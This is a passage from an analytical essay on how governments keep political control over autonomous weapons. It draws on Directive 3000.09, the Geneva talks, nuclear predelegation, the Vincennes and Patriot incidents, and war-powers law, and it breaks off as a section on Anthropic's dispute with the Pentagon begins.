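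It is harder to say whether the memorandum weakens the directive. The directive is department policy, not statute, so on a broad reading the new board could waive the senior reviews. On a narrower reading, the directive's own procedure still applies, and only the deputy secretary can waive them. This matters because a waiver can itself be an act of political control. A deputy secretary who knows that a drone attacks the wrong vehicle once in 200 flights, and decides that the emergency justifies fielding it, is a political appointee accepting a known risk. But if a board removes 30 obstacles in an afternoon, including the test that would have revealed that error rate, no official has accepted the risk, because none of them knew about it.

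American leaders can also rewrite the directive at any time, although Congress has required the department since late 2023 to notify it of changes within 30 days. This doesn't necessarily make the framework bad, since elected governments are entitled to change their policies. The French committee's guidelines are only advice to a minister, so neither framework reliably restrains the leaders at its top.

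### Oversight before, during and after an attack

People can control a weapon through its technology, through the way its operators work with it, and through the institutions that govern those operators. They can do each of these before, during or after the weapon's use. The Netherlands had some arrangement in all nine of the resulting positions around 2020:

| | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
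| Institutions | A UN or NATO mandate for the mission | The military's targeting process | An evaluation for parliament |
| Operators | Rules of engagement and an assigned area | A controller who clears the release of weapons | A report that the military police pass to prosecutors |
| Technology | A setting for how freely the weapon may fire | Guidance that corrects some missiles in flight | An assessment of the damage |

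The three layers depend on one another. Prosecutors cannot judge whether an operator acted reasonably if the weapon kept no record of what its sensors showed. An untrained operator may be unable to explain even a perfect record. If no institution has the power to demand an explanation, even a well-trained operator with good records may never have to give one.

Autonomous weapons weaken political control most while the weapon is in use. The controller who clears each weapon release is no longer there or has little time to act. The targeting process continues, but soldiers run it themselves, and no independent body watches the weapon as it operates. That leaves more work for the people who set limits beforehand and those who examine the records afterwards.

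Many deployments last for weeks, so an outside inspector could oversee an autonomous weapon while it is deployed, although the inspector could not usefully veto individual shots. An inspector with access to the weapon's records could suspend it after a second mistaken identification instead of waiting for the mission to end. A government might reasonably refuse to give an outsider that power in the middle of a war, but it would be harder to justify withholding the records.

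The last column is less useful if nobody acts on it. Dutch evaluations covered the rules of engagement and how often forces used their weapons, but the findings often did not reach the next mandate. One reason is probably that the UN or NATO wrote the mandate, while the Dutch government did the evaluation. Findings about software could also fail to reach the next version if one ministry investigates a mistaken attack and another buys the software.

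### Weapons hold, tight and free

Air-defence crews already use a setting to pass limits down to a weapon. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at targets they have positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. Rules of engagement and the law still apply in each case.

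Changing from weapons tight to weapons free reverses the burden of proof. Suppose a radar shows 50 aircraft, and the crew has identified two as hostile and 41 as friendly but can't identify the other seven. Under weapons tight, the crew may fire only at the two hostile aircraft, while weapons free also allows it to fire at the seven unidentified ones. That can make sense in a war zone where no civilian aircraft are left, but it would be reckless over a busy airport, where some of the seven might be airliners. The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets.

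These settings are useful for political control because a minister with no technical training can understand them. She can reserve for herself the decision to go to "weapons free", and a crew can apply it within seconds.

With autonomous weapons, though, the same setting may mean different things in different software. Like the border drones' rule for returning fire, "positively identified as hostile" has to be turned into a confidence threshold, perhaps a score of 0.9 from an image classifier. If an update lowers the threshold to 0.8, the weapon will attack more targets while the status board still shows "tight". A minister who keeps control of the status should therefore also keep control of the threshold, or at least of the resulting error rate. Someone also has to specify whether "hold" allows the software to fire in self-defence.

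### A drone picket in a strait

Suppose fast boats from a neighbouring country have attacked two tankers in a strait, and a cabinet sends armed drone boats to protect shipping. The order might pass down like this:

| Who decides | What they fix | What they hear back |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet | The purpose, a limit of 30 days, and no shots into the neighbour's waters | Every shot within an hour, and a weekly account that includes near misses |
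| Defence minister | The type of drone, the software version and the acceptable error rate; she reserves weapons free | Changes in the error rate and requests for updates |
| Joint commander | Rules of engagement, a patrol area of 20 by 5 nautical miles, and weapons tight | Every change of status and every near miss |
| Captain of the task group | Tonight's mission, which is six drones from dusk to dawn against armed fast boats within two miles of a tanker | Faults, contacts and attacks |
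| Watch officer | When to switch the drones to automatic and when to stop them | Live tracks and video |
| Nobody; the software calculates | Which boat matches the description, and when to fire | Not applicable, but it sends its records to the watch officer |

Suppose a boat with a rocket launcher comes within two miles of a tanker one night, and a drone sinks the boat. The cabinet had allowed its forces to sink attackers in that strait that month, and the people below it had narrowed that permission until it covered six drones on that one night. If they narrowed it competently and the cabinet understood what it was approving, the shot had political authority even though no minister chose the boat or was consulted before the drone fired.

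A second boat fires at the tanker and flees towards the coast. The drone chasing it has to stop at the edge of the neighbour's waters. The watch officer wants it to continue, but the cabinet set that limit, so neither she, the captain nor the joint commander can allow it. A sensible rule is that anyone in the chain of command can tighten a limit, but only whoever set it, or someone above them, can relax it. Under this rule, the watch officer can still switch every drone to weapons hold on her own authority.

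A drone runs out of ammunition and passes its target to the nearest armed drone. If both are on the same mission, the handover changes nothing the captain decided. But if the second drone is protecting a survey ship and may fire only in that ship's defence, the handover gives it a new mission, which the chain of command would have to approve first under the French guidelines.

The framework has worked well so far, but the classifier poses a harder problem because it sometimes mistakes local fishermen's long metal net poles for launchers. During the first 11 nights, the drones come close to firing on four fishing boats, and the watch officer stops them each time. If the captain reports only shots fired, the cabinet learns that the picket has sunk one attacker and harmed nobody else, but does not learn about the four near misses.

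A report of the four near misses would change the cabinet's estimate of the risk. Four in 11 nights is equivalent to about 11 over the 30-day mission. If watch officers catch nine out of ten, the picket will sink roughly one fishing boat in that time. Ministers might still decide to continue, or they might withdraw the drones, require a person to confirm each target, or warn fishermen to stay away from the tankers, but they would decide with some understanding of the risk. The officers may have no wish to deceive anyone, since near misses look like successes to a crew that prevented the sinkings.

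On day 15 the manufacturer offers an update that halves the number of near misses but fails to recognise some of the attackers' boats. Because the minister fixed the software version and the error rate, the captain has to ask her about the update, even if he regards it as routine maintenance. She then has to decide whether fewer dead fishermen are worth more danger to the tankers. Without that entry in her row of the table, the manufacturer and a maintenance crew would have made the decision.

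The example also has a limit, since the watch officer could stop the drones only because she had a working link and several seconds to use it.

### What states have agreed in Geneva

International talks on autonomous weapons take place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

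In 2019 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons. One is that states should ensure accountability for new weapons in accordance with international law, including by operating them "within a responsible chain of human command and control". This comes closest to an international statement of the principle of political control, but it is not binding and does not say who should be at the top of the chain, so even a military junta could satisfy it with careful procedures.

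The same group of government experts met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to work on more detailed "elements" for a possible instrument. The group reached consensus on the night of 4 September 2026, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, records a summary by the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch. The elements describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirm that the law of armed conflict applies, and require human judgement and control to ensure compliance with it. They also include measures to reduce risks over a weapon's life and to preserve responsibility. They leave open whether any instrument should be binding.

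The definition was an important part of the bargain. A draft definition in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covered weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) urged governments not to narrow the definition in a later draft. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair put on record shortly before the final text was adopted that a system's capability was what mattered. The group had rejected proposals to base the definition on a weapon's purpose or primary function. Under such a definition, a government could have exempted an armed drone by saying it had designed the drone mainly for surveillance.

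The chair also distinguished a specific group of targets from a category of targets. If the captain in the strait orders an attack on a particular formation of boats that her staff has identified, the staff has determined the targets. If she orders the drones to attack "armed fast boats" and the software decides which boats qualify, the definition covers the drones. On this reading, it probably also covers many of the weapons that the French committee calls partially autonomous. France could therefore truthfully say that it has renounced lethal autonomous weapons while using systems that are lethal autonomous weapons under the Geneva text.

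Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had forced important deletions from the elements at the last minute. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new obligations and did not require constant direct human control. It also said that the text did not rule out autonomous functions within mission limits that a person had authorised beforehand, which is close to what the French committee permits.

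The treaty's parties met again in November 2026 to decide what to do with the elements. They gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding, Anews reports. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had supported a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

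### Should the limits be binding?

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons argue that governments have talked for long enough. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups asked for one year of negotiations, before armies come to depend on these weapons. An official from one of the groups accused some states of "weaponizing" the consensus rule. By August, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft elements, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the UN human rights office fears weapons that target people will otherwise reach armed groups and criminals.

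Austria added that without common rules, countries will interpret existing law in many different ways. The difference between the French and Geneva definitions suggests this is already happening.

Opponents reply that the law of armed conflict already covers these weapons. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. It also said that human control is important for complying with the law, but that each state should decide what form it takes. Russia made this statement two months after the drone strike in Zaporizhzhia. If the Ukrainian findings are right, Russia's wording may rule out very little. Turkey also opposes a binding instrument, and does not want the elements to restrict legitimate research or require anyone to share source code. The United States opposed binding rules in November,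 according to Yeni Şafak.

Britain and China were harder to classify. Both welcomed the elements and wanted the work to continue by consensus under the same treaty. Consensus lets a government block rules it dislikes, but it also keeps the states with the most advanced weapons in the negotiations. A treaty that Russia and the United States refused to join would still bind its members and might influence other states, but it would not apply to some of the armies most likely to use such weapons.

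Opponents are right that there is no legal vacuum, but a cabinet cannot learn from the existing rules how large an area a drone may search, for how long, or which near misses officers must report. States could in principle agree on such limits, and the elements are a first step toward doing so.

It may be very hard to check whether states obey limits on autonomous weapons. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is an encouraging precedent, because states adopted it before such weapons were in wide use. But inspectors can recognise a laser built to blind people, and armies had other ways to achieve most of what it offered. The limits on a drone may consist of a few lines of software that its owner can change overnight. Armies also badly want autonomy, not least because jamming makes piloted drones unreliable. A treaty could require states to keep records of each attack, which would make later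 investigations easier, but governments would probably resist showing those records to their enemies.

Even a treaty that was hard to verify would be harder to set aside than a national policy. An American defence secretary can rewrite Directive 3000.09, and a French minister can ignore an advisory committee. A state that wants to leave the 1980 convention has to give a year's notice, and if it is at war when the year ends, it remains bound until the fighting is over. A binding protocol would therefore limit what future leaders could do with autonomous weapons when they were most tempted to use them. This would take some decisions away from elected governments, but an elected government would have made the commitment, and its successors could still leave if they decided to well before they needed the weapons.

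## Authority given in advance when there is no time to ask

The watch officer in the strait could stop a drone because she had several seconds to do it. A crew under missile attack may have little more than that. Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 15 kilometres away, flying straight at the ship at 300 metres a second:

15,000 m ÷ 300 m/s = 50 s

If a missile is 50 seconds from hitting a ship, the crew needs 10 seconds to get a firm track, and an interceptor needs 15 seconds to reach the missile, 25 seconds remain for a decision. A missile three times as fast would hit the ship in under 17 seconds, which leaves no time for a decision. Nobody can find a defence minister, explain the situation and get an answer that quickly, so any permission to shoot must already exist.

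The lack of time to ask justifies authorising a ship's crew in advance to shoot down an incoming missile, but not to bomb the port the attackers sailed from, because the crew has time to ask before doing that. The attackers' boat is a harder case because it may be about to launch again, which makes waiting dangerous. But if the crew may strike the boat first, a permission to defend the ship starts to become a permission to attack.

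It matters whether leaders predelegate a defined defensive act or a decision to attack or escalate. In a defined defensive act, the weapon may hit only what is about to kill the people it protects. Advance authority to attack or escalate also delegates the decision to expand the conflict, which is the one that most clearly belongs to political leaders. Leaders have sometimes delegated it anyway, mainly because they feared they would be dead when it had to be made.

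### Always and never

Governments have thought about this problem longest for nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon should always work when the right person orders its use and never otherwise. In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), Feaver called this the always/never dilemma because measures that serve one aim tend to harm the other.

Suppose a weapon receives orders through two independent channels. Each channel passes on a genuine order 95 per cent of the time, and each has a 1 per cent chance of producing a false one during a crisis. If the weapon acts only when both channels agree, it carries out about 90 per cent of genuine orders and acts on a false one in 0.01 per cent of crises. If either channel is enough, it carries out 99.75 per cent of genuine orders but acts on a false one in about 2 per cent of crises. Better channels would improve all four numbers, but someone would still have to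 choose between the two designs.

President Dwight Eisenhower worried that a Soviet attack could kill him or cut his communications before he ordered retaliation. If no one else could give the order, the Soviet Union might have hoped to escape retaliation. *NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy*, a 1956 policy paper reproduced by Wellerstein (2020), let the president decide what authority, if any, to give in advance. Eisenhower gave advance approval for using nuclear weapons in air defence that year and approved broader guidelines in May 1957. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) recounts how Eisenhower's officials then revised the detailed instructions until 1960.

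The instructions treated defence and retaliation differently. According to the National Security Archive, the research institute that obtained the papers, senior commanders could use nuclear weapons without consulting the president against targets such as incoming bombers or submarines about to launch missiles at the United States. Eisenhower thought this "a very much less serious matter", because the explosions would be far from civilians. Before retaliating for a Soviet strategic attack, a commander had to make every effort to reach the president that did not put the survival of his own command at risk. If the Soviets had attacked only American forces overseas, he could strike the attackers but could not automatically strike Soviet territory.

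Eisenhower added other limits. The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* describes a 1957 draft that restricted commanders to necessary weapons and military targets and required an immediate report to the president. The authority lapsed as soon as a commander could reach the president or his successor. Burr's documents also show Eisenhower tightening the wording so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He resisted letting top commanders pass it down to local ones, and he sent the deputy defence secretary to make sure they all understood the instructions the same way.

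Even so, defence could have turned into escalation, because the instructions allowed a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack on American forces overseas. If Warsaw Pact tanks had overrun the American army in West Germany, the US commander in Europe could have been the first to use nuclear weapons. Eisenhower had reservations about this but accepted the risk because he did not think Soviet leaders would choose to destroy themselves.

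He gained a deterrent that could still work if he were killed, but gave up the final decision when it would have mattered most. The policy was also secret, so voters could not judge it. When Barry Goldwater raised predelegation in the 1964 election campaign, President Lyndon Johnson denied that any such authority existed, although he had approved essentially the same instructions that March. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, advised him to make a statement, but Johnson did not correct the record.

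### Locks and a promise

Coded locks serve the "never" side of the dilemma. In 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons in Europe, including some held by allied troops. No one can arm a locked weapon without the right code, so a lock would stop even an officer who was willing to disobey instructions like Eisenhower's.

A lock also stops a loyal officer if the people with the code are dead. Leaders can avoid this by giving the code to senior commanders, but then the lock protects only against those commanders' subordinates and thieves. The United States kept such locks off its submarine missiles for most of the Cold War, partly because submarines are hard to contact, and instead required several crew members to act together. A cabinet could put a similar lock on armed drones and keep the code that lets them attack outside their assigned area, but the drones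 might then be useless there when the cabinet most wanted them.

Today the president is "the sole authority for employing U.S. nuclear weapons", according to a Pentagon handbook quoted by The Republic of Agora (2025). Predelegation may still exist, since a sole authority can delegate. In 1998 unnamed sources said some elements of it remained, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*.

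In November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement rules out letting a machine decide to launch, but it does not require the human to be a political leader, so Eisenhower's instructions would have complied with it. The statement is not a treaty, and neither side agreed to inspections. By 2026 Xi was still in office but Biden was not, so the American commitment depended on his successor's willingness to keep it.

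### The *Vincennes*

Most predelegated authority concerns conventional weapons, and air-defence failures show that it can go wrong even when it permits only defence. On 3 July 1988, while the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, its crew fired on an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, in the belief that it was an F-14 fighter. All 290 people on board died.

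William Rogers, captain of the USS *Vincennes*, had authority to fire before anyone fired at him. After an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS *Stark* in 1987, American commanders in the Gulf received revised rules of engagement that allowed them to act on "hostile intent", according to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The authority was defensive, but using it required a commander to judge what someone else was planning.

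Rogers also had time to ask. He requested permission to shoot if the aircraft ignored his warnings, and Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the task force, agreed and told him to warn it. But Less had no usable real-time data link to the ship, so he approved the request knowing only what its crew told him, with no independent check on the facts.

The ship's Aegis combat system had most of the facts right. It showed the airliner climbing through 12,000 feet at about 380 knots and transmitting a civilian code. Its design still contributed to the mistake in two ways:

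- The large screens that the captain used could not show altitude in real time.
- The device that read aircraft identification codes stayed pointed at the airfield unless an operator moved it by hand. It probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground, whose code an operator then attached to the airliner.

The crew then made the situation worse. One operator kept reporting that the aircraft was descending, though his own display would have shown it climbing. Navy medical experts suggested that he expected an attack and unconsciously made the evidence fit, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The senior air-defence officer passed the reports on without checking the display in front of him. The investigators concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the combat system alone.

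Cox (2018), the navy's chief historian, puts more of the blame on the computer. He writes in *The Fog of War* that Rogers asked about a track number that the system had reassigned to an American jet over the Gulf of Oman. That jet was descending, so Rogers received an accurate answer about the wrong aircraft. The official investigation, however, ruled out a mix-up of tracks on the data link between ships. In both accounts, the ship's own radar showed the airliner climbing.

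Lack of time is only part of the explanation. Investigators estimated that Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, although the general who reviewed their report put his real decision window at under a minute. In the same few minutes, the captain of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, judged that the aircraft was an airliner. Cox writes that the captain did not say so because he assumed the crew of the *Vincennes* had better information than he did.

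Cox adds that Rogers had chased the gunboats into Iranian waters, against standing orders, and that Less did not know this when he allowed Rogers to fire on them. This exposes a weakness in any advance permission to act in self-defence. A commander who may shoot whenever he is threatened can widen his authority by going where the threats are. A drone with the same permission could do the same if its software sent it towards every suspicious contact, so limiting where a weapon may go also limits when it may fire.

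The Los Angeles Times reported in *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said Rogers never received "the clear evidence that he thought he needed" that the aircraft had not come to join the fight. In effect, the airliner's pilot had to prove that it was harmless, and may never have known that anyone was asking. The investigators found no culpable conduct by American personnel. The reviewing general issued a mild letter of censure to the air-defence officer, but the defence secretary had it withdrawn, and Rogers later received a medal.

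### The Patriots

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing its two crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams. The Patriot's software made the first mistake by classifying the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had authority to fire in self-defence and about a minute to decide.

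The British board of inquiry found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad, because they were based on weapons found around the world rather than those Iraq might use. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so its crew could not see the wider air picture. The crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system, and had little practice in recognising false alarms. The board thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

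Ten days later, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after misidentifying it as a ballistic missile, killing its pilot, Nathan White. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later criticised the system's largely automatic operation, in which crews had learned to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control.

More human control would probably have helped with the Patriots, but the crew of the *Vincennes* had plenty of control and misread correct information from their system. In both cases it would have helped to ask beforehand how often an alarm was likely to be true. Suppose coalition aircraft make 40,000 flights, the enemy fires one anti-radiation missile, and the software always recognises a real missile but mistakes one flight in 10,000 for one. It will raise about five alarms, and four of them will be friendly aircraft. A crew with a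 minute to decide has no time to work this out, but the officials who authorise automatic fire do, and they might then require a second sign of hostility before anyone fires.

### Signing a directive before the fight

In *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist S. Kate Devitt suggests that a commander should sign an "advance control directive" before deploying a system that nobody will be able to direct once it is in use. She models it on medical advance directives, in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide.

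The proposal covers systems that act too fast for people, such as automatic defences against cyberattack, and systems so slow that people stop paying attention, such as an underwater vehicle on a long patrol. The commander would first rehearse the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts, slowing down the fast systems and speeding up the slow ones until a person could follow them. The directive would then record, among other things:

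- the missions it authorises and the conditions in which the system is known to work;
- the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk;
- who is responsible for which functions, including the manufacturer; and
- what the system must record for later review.

More senior commanders would need a summary of the main decision points, and Devitt suggests that they should accept ultimate responsibility.

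The analogy is strongest on informed consent. A patient's signature means little if her doctors hid the risks. Devitt argues similarly that commanders given only part of the relevant information have not really authorised what follows. A Patriot commander who had rehearsed a week of false alarms would have understood much better what he was permitting.

The analogy is weaker when circumstances change. Devitt acknowledges ample evidence that medical directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and few people can foresee every combination of disease and treatment. She replies that engineers can limit an autonomous system to a few functions, and that it will not change its mind. But a drone limited to attacking trucks on one road may still endanger refugees who start using that road. The drone carries out its directive with nobody there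 to interpret it, whereas in a hospital a relative or doctor can see that the patient did not have the situation in mind. Similarly, a British prime minister writes letters telling the commanders of the country's nuclear submarines what to do if an attack destroys the government, and a human commander would open the letter.

Consent is a more basic difficulty, because a patient decides what may happen to her own body, while a commander uses a directive to decide what may happen to other people. Devitt answers the objection that commanders, unlike patients, are not at risk themselves by arguing that they risk legal responsibility and moral injury, the lasting distress of having done or permitted something wrong. Those risks may make commanders careful, but a fisherman who sails into the patrol area has still not consented. The directive's authority must come instead from the political leaders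 who authorised the force and the law that protects the fisherman.

This counts against Devitt's approach, which lets the commander's own attitude to risk shape the directive. If one captain tolerates a 1 per cent chance of hitting a civilian boat and another tolerates 5 per cent, a fisherman's safety depends on which captain is on duty. A cabinet should set the limit on risk, and a captain could tighten it but not relax it, as in the strait.

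Patients can also revoke a directive while they are still able to decide, and doctors can often stop a treatment they have begun. A commander may be unable to call back a weapon that has lost its communications link. Eisenhower's chiefs of staff ordered the Atlantic commander to warn the crews of retaliatory aircraft that they might be recalled before they reached their targets (Office of the Historian, *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*). No one can recall a ballistic missile after launch, and a directive needs to be much narrower when recall is impossible.

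### When the link fails

Someone also has to decide in advance what an autonomous weapon does when it loses contact, because it will do something. There are three main defaults:

| Default | What it preserves | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | The drone, and control over its next mission | An enemy can send every drone home by jamming, and perhaps follow them to the launch site |
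| Hold fire | Leaders' control over new attacks | The people the weapon was protecting may die |
| Continue within fixed limits | The mission | Nobody can stop the weapon when the situation changes |

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a version of the last default. Before launch, officers would load the mission's rules onto a separate chip, which would check each action with or without a link. The weapon's authority would lapse when it reached a limit on area, time or type of target. If the link was lost, an order revoking the mission would take effect only when it returned. Their example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, and the scheme has not yet been shown to work in combat.

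An expiry time limits how long a weapon can act against its government's wishes. Suppose a drone has authority to attack for 40 minutes and loses its link after five. Ministers agree a ceasefire at minute 10, but the drone can keep attacking for another 30 minutes. If its authority had lasted only 15 minutes, it could have broken the ceasefire for no more than five. The shorter limit has a military disadvantage, because an enemy can stop the drone from attacking by jamming its link for 15 minutes.

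The right default when a weapon loses its communications link depends on what the weapon is for. A gun that protects a base from incoming missiles should usually keep working, because the reason for giving it authority in advance still applies. A drone hunting for targets should usually hold fire, or return if it can. Armies that bought autonomous drones to get round jamming will object that a drone that stops attacking when jammed is of little use. The objection is fair, and a cabinet could accept it for a small area, a short time and targets that are hard to confuse with civilian ones. But the cabinet should understand before the launch that it is authorising attacks it could not call off.

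Whatever the default, a weapon should not treat silence as evidence of an attack. The order to the Atlantic commander came close to doing so, because it allowed him to assume that the United States had been attacked once he had tried every means of communication and established that communication was impossible. He could still consider other explanations for the silence, whereas a drone programmed to make the same inference could open fire because its antenna was broken.

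## Who holds the political leaders to account

Most of the limits that tie autonomous weapons to political decisions are ones that leaders place on other people and can loosen. A cabinet that authorizes a drone to act autonomously for 15 minutes can extend that to a month. This raises an objection to the whole principle of political control. Officers get their authority from ministers, who are supposed to get theirs from citizens. If citizens can't find out what ministers ordered, or can do nothing about it, a well-designed chain of command only helps ministers get their way.

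Political leaders can escape accountability for military decisions even in a democracy. Americans elected Lyndon Johnson in 1964 without knowing that he had approved nuclear predelegation. Elections also come years apart, and the "politically silent wars" that worry Dumouchel may not be an issue in them.

Political control still has value despite this objection, since generals who obeyed nobody would answer to even fewer people. But the objection does show that presidents and ministers, as well as captains, have to answer for the result, and that somebody outside the executive needs the power to correct them. Between elections, legislators, suppliers, judges and soldiers can all obstruct a leader, though their right to do so differs greatly.

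### Bombing without "hostilities"

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. Under the War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed over Richard Nixon's veto in 1973, a president who sends forces into hostilities must report it within 48 hours. The president must end the operation within 60 days unless Congress authorises it or extends the deadline, but can take another 30 days if the troops need that time to withdraw safely. The law does not define "hostilities".

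In March 2011 Barack Obama committed American forces to an air campaign against Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya. The War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit on hostilities without authorisation from Congress ran out on 20 May, and the operation continued without that authorisation. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, argued in his Senate testimony, *Libya and War Powers* (2011), that the operation did not amount to hostilities under the resolution because the mission was limited, American forces faced little danger, escalation was unlikely and the military means were modest. By then the United States was mostly refuelling and guiding its allies' aircraft, but it was also attacking air defences and firing missiles from Predator drones.

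That June, *The New York Times* reported that Obama had overruled the Pentagon's top lawyer and the acting head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, who both thought that the operation amounted to hostilities. The House of Representatives voted 295 to 123 against authorising the campaign, then 238 to 180 against restricting its funding. Ten members sued, but a federal judge ruled that they lacked standing. The campaign lasted until the end of October, and Congress never approved it or stopped it.

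A later administration took the argument further. On 2 September 2025 the US military began destroying boats that it said were smuggling drugs from Latin America. Donald Trump reported the first strike to Congress two days later, so the 60 days ended on 3 November. *The Washington Post* reported on 1 November that T. Elliot Gaiser, head of the Office of Legal Counsel, had told lawmakers that the strikes, which had killed more than 60 people, were not hostilities. An administration official said that drones launched from ships carried out most of the strikes, from too far away for the boats' crews to endanger any American.

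Koh relied on four factors, whereas the reported position in 2025 relied almost entirely on the danger to Americans. The difference matters in a case like the border drone that kills five foreign soldiers and starts a war. Under Koh's test, the risk of escalation would at least be considered. Under a test based only on danger to the attacker's own forces, the strike would not count as hostilities, because nobody on the drone's side was at risk when it fired. By the same reasoning, a president could send autonomous aircraft to destroy a weak country's army without asking Congress, if that army could not hit back.

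This reading has some support. The Resolution refers to introducing armed forces into hostilities, and Congress wrote it with Vietnam in mind, when the main fear was that more Americans would die. But its stated purpose is to ensure that Congress and the president decide together whether to enter a war, and a country can be at war without losing anyone.

The administration had also told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels. It needed that claim to argue that killing suspected smugglers was lawful, since police may not simply kill suspects. It therefore claimed the permissions soldiers have in war while denying that the conditions for giving Congress a say had been met.

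As far as the public record shows, people chose the targets in both campaigns. The legal argument does not depend on autonomy, but leaders could make it more often with autonomous weapons, because a weapon that needs no link to a nearby crew can keep Americans further from danger.

Congress could close the gap by defining hostilities according to what American forces do to other people. A 2021 bill from Senators Chris Murphy, Mike Lee and Bernie Sanders would have covered any use of lethal force by US forces, even remote or intermittent force, but it did not pass. A better definition would only give legislators the chance to object, and they may not want to. In October 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against a measure to stop the boat strikes.

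### What the Bundestag has to approve

In Germany, the government generally needs the consent of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, before it sends soldiers on an armed operation abroad. The Federal Constitutional Court established this in 1994, and an act of 2005 sets out the procedure. The government's request must state the mission, the area, the legal basis, the maximum number of soldiers, their capabilities, the duration and the cost. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but cannot amend it. It can also withdraw its consent later.

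Under the 2005 act, consent is necessary when soldiers are involved in an armed operation or are likely to be, whether or not they are in danger. In 2008 the court ruled that the government should have asked parliament before letting Germans fly in NATO surveillance aircraft over Turkey at the start of the Iraq War, even though the aircraft were unarmed. By this standard, it would be hard to argue that the people who launched armed drones at boats were not involved in an armed operation. An opposition party brought and won the case over the Turkey flights, whereas the American legislators who sued over Libya could not get a ruling on their complaint.

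The Bundestag has apparently never refused a government's request, but the need for its consent may still constrain governments, which may avoid making requests they expect to lose. Some votes have also been close. In November 2001, after the 11 September attacks, Chancellor Gerhard Schröder combined a vote on sending troops to fight alongside the Americans with a vote of confidence in his government. He needed 334 votes and got 336.

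One problem autonomous weapons would cause for this system is that capping the number of soldiers would do little to limit the force they can use. A mandate for 300 soldiers might cover 30 drones or 3,000. Parliament would also need to limit the number of weapons, the kinds of target and how long each weapon may act after launch.

The other problem is that an autonomous system could act before parliament has time to vote. In an emergency the German government may act first and ask for parliament's consent as soon as possible. In 2015 the constitutional court ruled on a 2011 operation in which German military aircraft evacuated people from Libya. It decided that if such an operation ends before parliament could have voted, the government has to inform parliament but does not need its consent afterwards. That rule makes sense for a rescue, but if an autonomous system could start and finish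 an attack in ten minutes, the exception might apply to everything it did. Parliament would have to consent when the government deploys the system, much as a cabinet gives authority in advance to a ship's crew.

The idea of human control over a weapon, usually discussed as a relationship between the weapon and its operator, can extend to democratic government. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires people and software together to respond to the relevant human reasons. If these include the reasons of the citizens in whose name the weapon is used, a fleet of autonomous weapons that responds perfectly to a president who ignores parliament is under one person's control but does not fully meet the condition.

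### Anthropic's two exceptions

A president can act without asking a legislature, but he usually cannot build advanced AI himself. This gives companies a chance to object, which they did not have when governments made their own rifles. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tested what happens when a company does object. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) contains the most detailed public account, and the two sides did not dispute most of the facts.

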